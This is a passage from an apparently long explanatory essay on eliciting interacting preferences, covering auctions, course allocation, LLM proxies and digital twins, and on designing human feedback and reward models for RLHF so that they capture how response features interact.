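A better test would resemble Agrawal and colleagues' experiment, which added the same adult to both sides of a dilemma. Students could choose between two courses, then choose again with the same third course added to both options. If many students change their minds, interactions are common even though few appear on the form.

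On the present evidence, reporting mistakes clearly cause losses, but how strongly courses interact remains uncertain. Comparing whole schedules is useful in either case, because students can choose the better one without saying whether a single course or a combination made it better.

### Language models that answer for a person

Language models can also save effort by answering detailed questions for a person who has described what they want in ordinary words. For example, a student who writes "I don't want two statistics courses" has expressed a preference that applies to thousands of possible schedules.

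Huang, Lock and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies*, tested this idea in small auctions with six items and three bidders. In one, the items were Apple headphones, tablets and pencils. Each bidder had a proxy, a program that asked them questions and bid for them. The researchers started with Lahaie and Parkes's method, which builds up an XOR bid from value and demand queries, and added a language model in stages:

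| Proxy | Interactions needed for 75% efficiency |
|---|---|
| Lahaie and Parkes's method | About 10 |
| Language model chooses the questions | About 10 |
| Language model also estimates the other bundles | 4 |
| The same, after one open question | 2 |

The improvement came from the language model's estimates for bundles the bidder had not given a value for, and letting the model choose the questions made almost no difference. A language model can predict that a pencil made for a tablet is worth more with the tablet, whereas the classical method starts with every bundle valued at zero. The proxy reduced each estimate by a quarter to avoid bidding too much.

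An open-ended question at the start let bidders describe their preferences in their own words, and halved the number of interactions again. This brought the total to the fivefold saving that Huang and colleagues report for approximately efficient outcomes. For exact values, they tested a hybrid that switches to the classical method after ten rounds and gradually phases out the language model's estimates. Like the classical method alone, the hybrid learned the bidder's values exactly, but it took about ten more interactions.

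The method would be hard to use with many items, because the language model estimates every bundle separately.

A more serious limitation is that all 27 bidders were simulated. GPT-4o-mini wrote a description of each bidder, used it to value the bundles and answer questions, and also ran the proxies. The values of a bidder invented by the same model may be easier for a proxy to guess than those of a real person. Huang and colleagues found that another model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, derived similar values from the same descriptions. This makes it less likely that the values depend on one model's quirks, but does not show that people have such values or would describe them as clearly.

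### One description in place of twenty answers

*LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment* (Soumalias, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to course allocation. A student fills in the Course Match form and writes a description of their preferences. A language model uses the description to answer about 300 comparison queries on the student's behalf, and a monotone-value network learns from these answers.

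The students were again simulated. A small Llama model rewrote each student's numerical values as a first-person text without numbers, and the same kind of model then answered the comparisons. To focus on learning, the researchers gave every course unlimited seats, so each student received the schedule with the highest predicted value.

With one description per student, schedules were worth 19.3% more on average than with the form alone. When students answered 20 comparisons through MLCM, the gain was 14.2%. The 95% confidence interval for the 19.3% gain runs from about 13% to 26%, which includes 14.2%, so the experiment shows that a description can do roughly as well as 20 answers, but not that it does better. About a quarter of the students got a worse schedule than the form alone would have given them.

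The language model answered only about 72% of comparisons correctly, and the method needed three features to cope with these errors. The first was step-by-step reasoning, which required the model to list the courses in each schedule and go through the student's preferences, complements and substitutes before answering. Without these steps, its accuracy fell to about 60%, and the gain fell to 3.3%, which was not statistically significant.

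Training also had to allow for wrong answers. The usual loss, −log p for an answer to which the network gives probability p, grows without limit as p approaches zero, so a few wrong answers can pull the network far from the student's true values. Soumalias and colleagues instead used generalised cross-entropy:

loss = (1 − p^q) / q

Here q is between 0 and 1. If p is 0.01, the usual loss is 4.6. With q at 0.5, the new loss is only 1.8 and can never exceed 2. The network can therefore fit most of the answers without fitting one that conflicts with them. Changing the loss raised the gain from 8.3% to 19.3%.

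The choice of questions mattered about as much. The best method, double Thompson sampling, draws two versions of the student's values that are both plausible given the answers so far. It finds the best schedule under each version and asks which schedule is better. The questions therefore compare schedules that might be best and for which the network's predictions are still uncertain. Every other method tested, including random questioning, gained only 10% to 11%.

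Soumalias and colleagues prove that the student's true values minimise the new loss as long as the language model is right more than half the time. With a limited number of answers, however, being right slightly more than half the time was not enough. When they replaced the language model with a program that made independent random mistakes, they found a gain of 26.5% at 70% accuracy and 4.3% at 60%, but at 55% students ended up with schedules worth 14% less than with the form alone.

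The real language model was slightly more than 70% accurate, but it produced a smaller gain than answers that were 70% accurate with random mistakes. This may be because its mistakes follow patterns. If a model always overlooks a certain preference, the errors don't cancel out and the network learns them. Soumalias and colleagues noticed that the language model was particularly unreliable when a choice depended on weighing numbers against each other.

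Better models should help. In a short pilot, OpenAI's o1 answered more than 80% of comparisons correctly, but the researchers stopped because of the cost. But even a perfect model can only use what the student wrote. The simulated students had the full list of complements and substitutes at hand when they wrote, and real students might forget to mention them, just as they left them off the form.

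### Evidence from real people

Larger studies have tested how well language models can stand in for real people, though they did not ask about bundles. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave a language model each person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions. They compared the model's answers with the person's in 19 new studies, on subjects from privacy to luxury goods.

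They measured accuracy as 100% minus the average error, expressed as a share of the answer scale:

| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 74.8% | 0.20 |
| Demographic details only | 74.6% | 0.15 |
| None | 73.4% | 0.08 |
| Random answers, no language model | 62.9% | 0.00 |

The model was almost as accurate without any information about the person, so its 75% accuracy is little evidence that it had captured the individual. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about predicting answers to personality questionnaires. In most of its tests, models stayed close to the average person's answers, so a low average error did not mean that they had captured the individual.

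Deciding who should get an item depends on how people's values differ. A proxy that assigns everyone typical values might reflect that a tablet and its pencil are worth more together, but it could not be used to identify which bidder wants them more. The correlation across people is therefore the more relevant measure here, and at 0.20 it is low.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to proxies, because Peng and colleagues asked about new topics, while a proxy has a description of what the person wants from the decision at hand. Peng and colleagues also mention an earlier study by Park and colleagues that got more encouraging results using two-hour interviews. But neither Huang and colleagues nor Soumalias and colleagues report how well their proxies do without any information about the individual. That test would show how much of the gain comes from general knowledge.

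Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) comes closer to a real market. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to buy and sell. Claude agents then traded for them without further instructions, and the employees exchanged the actual goods. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. Participants were broadly satisfied, and 46% said they would pay for such a service.

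Participants also ranked four parallel versions of the market by everything they had bought and sold in each. Twenty-eight of them had a stronger Claude model in one version and a weaker one in another. The stronger model got better prices, but only 17 of the 28 preferred its overall result, which is not far from chance. Anthropic describes the project as a pilot with volunteers, and the project did not compare the interviews with other ways of finding out what people want.

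A short interview can easily miss an interaction. One agent judged its owner's taste correctly and bought him a snowboard, but he already had an identical one, so the second added little.

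## Designing human feedback for interacting values

Developers who collect data for a reward model have to decide what raters see, what to ask them, which model to fit to the answers and which questions to ask next. The work on auctions and course allocation is relevant to all four decisions, but raters differ from bidders in ways that limit how much of it applies.

### Whole responses or separate criteria

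Adding up separate scores for each criterion loses the interactions between criteria, whereas raters who judge a whole response combine the criteria themselves. Raters should therefore see enough at once to judge the interactions that matter, which may mean showing them a whole set of bakery names or a whole conversation.

*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen et al., 2026) tested rubric scoring against pairwise comparison with 51 lawyers and 30 legal tasks. The researchers instructed a language model to answer each task at three levels of quality. The lawyers scored answers to some tasks with expert-written rubrics and compared answers to other tasks in pairs. Rankings from comparisons had an average correlation of 0.91 with the intended order, against 0.15 for rankings from rubric scores. The gap was smaller for single judgments, with the better answer winning 67% of comparisons and 54% of pairs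 when rubric scores decided the winner. The median time was 1.9 minutes for a comparison and 4.7 minutes for a rubric.

Interactions may not explain this difference. The better answers were usually longer. In a follow-up with 300 pairs, the researchers reversed which answer was longer and linked about two-thirds of the lawyers' preference for better answers to length. The rubrics may also have used the wrong criteria. When the researchers compared answers of different quality on single criteria, both answers got the same points about three-quarters of the time, and no aggregation rule can recover a difference that the criteria miss.

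Part of the advantage may come from comparison itself, regardless of what is compared. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), experts judged separate aspects of image quality. On the same 612 pairs, they agreed with each other more when they compared two images directly than when the researchers inferred their preferences from separate ratings of the two images (0.37 against 0.31, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

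A sum of separate judgments sometimes predicts overall preferences well. Raters in *SpeechCritic* (2026) compared speech samples on five aspects and overall. An equal-weight sum of the five judgments predicted most of the overall choices, and a model with separate weights for each aspect was no more accurate, at 92.1%. People's values may be close to additive in this case, but the result could also come from what Yang and colleagues call a "halo effect", in which a rater's overall impression influences the scores for single criteria. A rater who likes a sample may mark it up on all five aspects, and the sum then predicts the overall choice even if the rater didn't reach it by adding up the aspects. Using different raters for the overall judgment would remove this problem.

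### A test with four versions

A developer can measure an interaction directly by making four versions of one response, with neither of two features, with A only, with B only and with both. Suppose A is the dose of a medicine and B is the body weight that the dose assumes. The interaction is the difference between B's marginal value with A and without it:

interaction = [r(both) − r(A)] − [r(B) − r(neither)]

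In the Bradley-Terry model, if people choose one version over another with probability p, the difference in score is log(p / (1 − p)). Suppose "both" beats "A" in 80% of comparisons, but "B" beats "neither" in only 50%, because a body weight (B) is useless without a dose (A). The score differences are log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 and log(0.5/0.5) = 0, so the interaction is 1.39 − 0 = 1.39. The features are complements if the interaction is positive and substitutes if it is negative.

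With 100 independent comparisons for each of the two pairs, the standard error is

√(1/(100 × 0.8 × 0.2) + 1/(100 × 0.5 × 0.5)) = 0.32

The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from about 0.76 to 2.01, which excludes zero. Detecting weaker interactions takes many more comparisons. An 80% chance of detecting an interaction of 0.5 requires about 250 comparisons per pair, and an interaction of 0.25 requires about 1,000.

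Comparing the other versions can test the scale. If "A" beats "neither" 70% of the time, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that "both" will beat "neither" about 90% of the time. If people choose "both" much less often than that, the formula doesn't describe their choices well, and the figure of 1.39 is unreliable. If B clearly improves the response alone but clearly worsens it when A is present, no change of scale can make the values additive, so this reversal is stronger evidence of an interaction than any number on the scale.

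It is hard to make versions that differ only in the two features. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) used a language model to rewrite responses to measure how a single feature affects reward models' scores. The rewriter also made unrequested changes, such as correcting typos. They therefore rewrite the response a second time to reverse the change, and compare the two rewrites with each other instead of with the original, since both rewrites have had their typos corrected. A developer who makes four versions can likewise put all of them through the rewriter the same number of times.

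Reber and colleagues' proof assumes that the reward for these unwanted changes adds to the reward for everything else. An interaction test can mislead if this assumption is false. Suppose that adding B also improves the layout. If the better layout is worth 0.5 with or without A, it cancels out in the subtraction, but if it is worth 0.5 only when A is present, it looks like an interaction between A and B.

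A developer can use the same four versions to test a reward model without collecting more human answers. If people's choices give an interaction of 1.39 and the reward model's scores give zero, the model has not learned the interaction. The developer can then add comparisons between such versions to the training data, which may contain few examples of one feature without the other.

### How many interactions to include

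For twelve yes-or-no criteria, the number of parameters depends on which interactions the model allows:

| Interactions allowed | Parameters |
|---|---|
| None (additive) | 12 |
| Any within four separate groups of three | 28 |
| All pairs | 78 |
| All pairs and triples | 298 |
| All combinations | 4,095 |

Running the four-version test on all 66 pairs, at 200 comparisons per pair, would take 13,200 comparisons. Even if no criteria interacted, about three pairs would pass a 5% significance threshold by chance. It makes more sense to start with pairs that probably interact, such as those where one criterion depends on the other or both require similar information, and to retest any positive result on new responses.

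Survey researchers have long used conjoint experiments to reduce the number of questions they need to ask. *From Prompts to Preferences* (2026) explains that these experiments vary attributes independently, so researchers can estimate the value of each attribute level from the same choices. To keep surveys short, researchers may show only some of the possible combinations, but they can then mistake an interaction for the value of something else.

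Suppose there are three features and people see only four of the eight versions: A alone, B alone, C alone and all three. Each feature appears in half of the versions, and knowing whether one feature is present gives no information about any other. The estimate of C's value is the average for the two versions with C minus the average for the two without it. If C is worth nothing, and A and B are worth nothing apart but 1.39 together, this gives

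(0 + 1.39)/2 − (0 + 0)/2 = 0.69

C appears valuable because, among these four versions, A and B occur together only when C is present. A developer who suspects that A and B interact therefore also needs to show a version with A and B but not C.

### Choosing under a limit

A limit on length, reading time or the number of items forces raters to give something up, as prices do for bidders answering a demand query. For example, a developer could show someone twelve optional paragraphs of 50 words each and ask for the best 200-word answer. There are 495 ways to choose four paragraphs, so someone who chooses carefully ranks one combination above 494 others. Someone who finds two paragraphs useful only together can choose both, although neither would get a high score alone.

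A limit can reveal combinations that prices cannot. The bidder in an earlier example who valued ten licences at 99 and eleven at 110 never asked for ten at any price per licence, but would choose ten if that were the most allowed. But a choice under a limit doesn't show how much better the chosen combination is than the alternatives, and people may consider only a few of them.

The best evidence on this kind of question comes from participatory budgeting, in which residents vote on how to spend public money. In knapsack voting, each voter picks any set of projects whose total cost fits the budget. *Knapsack Voting for Participatory Budgeting* (2020) describes an interface with a bar that shows how much of the budget the voter has used, and a similar bar could count words.

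In *Rank, Pack, or Approve*, Gelauff and Goel (2024) analysed votes from a platform that has served more than 150 budgeting processes, most of them run by American local governments and foundations. Some residents voted on the same projects under two rules. In most elections, they picked significantly more expensive projects when they could approve a fixed number than when they had to stay within the budget. The form of the limit therefore affects what people choose, so asking them for the best four paragraphs may favour longer paragraphs than asking for the best 200 words.

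Researchers disagree about how much work knapsack voting is for voters. Gelauff and Goel cite one study suggesting it might be too burdensome and another that found it less so in practice. In their own data, voters spent longer on more complex ballots but were no more likely to abandon them.

The platform loses information about combinations because it counts the votes for each project separately and funds projects in order of votes. Suppose a town can afford two projects, and every voter wants one playground and one other thing. Half choose the north playground and half the south one, while 40% choose a library, 35% a garden and 25% a footpath. The two playgrounds have the most votes, so the town builds both, although nobody chose both. A developer who collects choices under a limit should therefore train the reward model on the whole combination each person chose, compared with other combinations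 within the limit.

### Learning from edits

Editing is a more natural way for people to search. Someone correcting a draft can add two complementary parts at once or delete a repetition. The original and corrected drafts then form a pair of responses that differ mainly in what the person cared about.

Shivaswamy and Joachims (2012), in *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning*, studied a system that learns from users' small improvements to its responses. In each round, the system presents the response it scores highest, and the user returns a better one, which need not be the best possible. The system then increases the weights of features in the user's response and decreases the weights of those in its own. If every improvement closes at least a share α of the gap to the best response, the average loss after T rounds is at most a constant divided by α√T, so halving this limit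 takes four times as many rounds.

The guarantee assumes that value is a weighted sum of features, so interactions need features of their own. Suppose a user deletes a worked example from an explanation with a diagram that makes the same point, and later adds a worked example to an explanation without a diagram. If the system has only a weight for worked examples, the first edit lowers it by 1 and the second raises it back to 0, so the system has learned nothing. If the system also has a feature for "diagram and worked example together", the weight for worked examples still returns to 0, but the weight for the combination stays at −1.

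Edits from experts can train a useful reward model. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, used 1,282 paragraphs written by language models, each paired with a professional writer's edited version. About 1,000 of these pairs were enough to train a model that agreed with human judgments of writing quality 74% of the time, on a benchmark where the general-purpose language models they tested performed close to chance. Nine experienced writers then compared texts and agreed with the reward model's choice 66% of the time, or 72% when its scores for the texts differed by more than one point.

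Companies could also learn from the edits users make when they revise drafts for their own purposes. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, note that each edit provides an example to imitate, a comparison in which the edited version wins, and a penalty based on how much text the user changed. They prove that learning from each of these has different strengths. In tests with simulated users, a method that chose among models trained in these ways did best.

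Of the three ways to learn from an edit, using its size is the least suitable for interacting values. Deleting a repeated paragraph changes hundreds of characters, while correcting a dose may change only one digit, even though the wrong dose made the whole answer dangerous. Treating the edit as a comparison between the original and edited answers avoids this problem, because the loss doesn't depend on how many characters changed.

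### Which questions to ask next

Once the developer has a first model, new questions should focus on the responses it scores highly. Soumalias and colleagues explicitly compare course allocation to RLHF, because in both, accurate prediction matters only as a means to a good final choice. For the models they fitted to simulated students' forms, the correlation between predicted and true rankings was 0.27 across all schedules but only 0.12 among the 10% that students valued most, where accuracy mattered most. These correlations rose to 0.39 and 0.28 when a language model answered, on the student's behalf, comparisons chosen to find the best schedule.

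Choices under a limit (demand queries) and direct judgments (value queries) can serve different purposes in this search. Hwang (2026), in *Portfolio Preference Elicitation in Institutional Crossing Markets*, simulated investors who wanted to trade several shares at once, where buying one share can offset the risk of another. With 18 questions per investor, either kind of query alone achieved about half of the best possible total, while twelve demand queries followed by six value queries achieved 88%. Combining the two also worked best in the MLHCA auctions.

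The corresponding procedure for a reward model would start by collecting edits or choices made under a limit and fitting a model to them. People would then compare the combinations the model ranks highest with close alternatives, including versions that lack one feature. None of these studies tested this sequence on raters of language model responses, and Hwang's investors answered without error.

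### Training raters to fit the model

Developers can also change how people answer to better fit the model. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tested this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), using a simple game in which a vehicle loses a point for each move, gains one for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its goal. Participants learned these rules and then chose between pairs of short paths. The researchers tried to get them to choose based on either the sum of the rewards along each path or its regret, which measures how far the vehicle's decisions fell short of the best ones. A path that collects a coin while moving away from the goal might have a higher sum of rewards than another path but also more regret.

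Three kinds of intervention had different effects:

- **Showing the numbers.** When participants saw each path's sum or regret, their choices moved significantly towards that measure. This is only possible if the researchers already know the true rewards.
- **Training.** Teaching people to calculate either measure also worked. When they moved on to a different game, the training still had a significant effect for the sum but not for regret, perhaps because learning regret had tired them.
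- **Changing the question.** "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved choices significantly towards the sum. "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had a smaller effect on regret that was not significant.

The training and question experiments had only nine or ten people in each group. In a version of the game with random events, asking "Which path do you prefer to start with?" moved people significantly towards regret, although the researchers had designed the question to favour a third measure. The reward functions learned from people's answers usually improved, but in one experiment, training people to use the sum made the reward functions worse.

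In this game, the researchers knew what every path was worth, so they could tell whether an intervention helped, but raters of chatbot responses often have values that nobody has written down. Suppose a developer trains raters to give one point for each useful element. Before the training, they are indifferent between an explanation with a diagram and one that adds a worked example making the same point. Afterwards, if their choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, the extra point makes them choose the longer explanation 73% of the time. An additive model fits the new data better, but the fit shows only that the raters followed their instructions, and the reward model will encourage repetition.

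Training raters corrects noise when it helps them apply a standard they already accept, such as by teaching them to check doses or read both responses to the end, but it hides interactions when it tells them how to combine the parts. A developer can find out which has happened by running the four-version test with trained and untrained raters. If the interaction disappears after training, the developer can check which group's judgments better predict a result that matters, such as whether readers of each version can solve the next problem.

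Different questions can also provide different information. In Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' example, the sum of rewards shows that winning a lottery is better than losing, while regret shows that buying a ticket was a bad decision. A developer who knows which question produced each answer can learn from both.

### Where the analogy with auctions fails

Nobody has a complete list of the features that matter in a response, whereas an auctioneer knows what is for sale. Yang and colleagues suggest that experienced lawyers recognise qualities, such as persuasive force, that they find difficult to list in advance. A four-version test can't find an interaction involving a feature that nobody has thought of, so developers also need comparisons between ordinary responses. They can look for new features where the predictions of a flexible model and a simple one differ most, as Agrawal and colleagues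 did with the Moral Machine.

Most auction theory results on how many queries are needed assume exact answers. In Yang and colleagues' study, a lawyer's choice matched the majority of the other lawyers only 66% of the time. If each answer were correct with that probability and errors were independent, a majority vote would need about 25 answers to be right 95% of the time. But some of the disagreement may reflect different values, in which case more answers would only show more reliably which view is most common.

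Unlike an auction, which keeps each bidder's values separate, a reward model usually pools many raters' choices, and pooling can hide an interaction. Suppose half the raters choose B alone over neither feature 50% of the time, and both features over A alone 80% of the time, so A and B are complements for them. For the other half, the percentages are reversed and the features are substitutes. The pooled rate is 65% for each comparison, which gives an interaction of zero.

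Pooling raters' answers can also create an apparent interaction, which was a concern with the Moral Machine data. Suppose every rater has additive values, but half value A at 3 and B at 0, while the other half value A at 0 and B at 3. If the developer compares every version with "neither", A and B each win 73% of the time, which gives each a score of 0.98. "Both" wins 95% of the time, which gives it a score of 3. The apparent interaction is 3 − 0.98 − 0.98, or about 1.05, although no rater has one. The four-version test avoids this error if the same mix of raters judges each pair, because A cancels out for every rater, as the extra adults did in Agrawal and colleagues' experiment.

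When preferences are pooled across raters, which of two responses ranks higher can depend on what other responses are in the data. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that Bradley-Terry training on mixed raters ranks responses by their Borda count, the average probability of being preferred to the alternatives. Suppose 55% of raters rank "both" first, then "A", then "B", while 45% rank "A" first, then "B", then "both". If the data includes only "both" and "A", "both" ranks higher. If it also includes "B", "both" averages 55% and "A" averages 72.5%, so adding B to A seems to make the response worse.

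Keeping each rater's answers together makes such differences easier to see. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), Qin and colleagues showed that pairwise comparisons alone cannot identify the different kinds of preference in a mixed group, and that this requires rankings of at least three responses. Having each person rank all four versions would meet this requirement, with little more reading than a few separate comparisons.

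The last difference is that the final allocation in the auctions that use machine learning relies only on what bidders have reported, whereas in RLHF the policy keeps searching after the questions end for responses with high predicted rewards, including combinations that no rater has seen. Misra and colleagues analyse a cautious alternative, which assigns each response the highest cost predicted by any cost model that fits the existing data well. This discourages the policy from producing combinations about which these models disagree. Misra and colleagues use this rule only in their theory, because it is impractical to compute in general.

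Cautious estimates also have a drawback when features are complements, because a valuable combination that nobody has tried will look no better than a bad one. The BOCA auction instead uses optimistic estimates, which direct its questions to bundles whose value might be high. A developer could likewise use optimistic estimates to choose which responses to show raters, while using cautious ones to decide what the policy should learn from.
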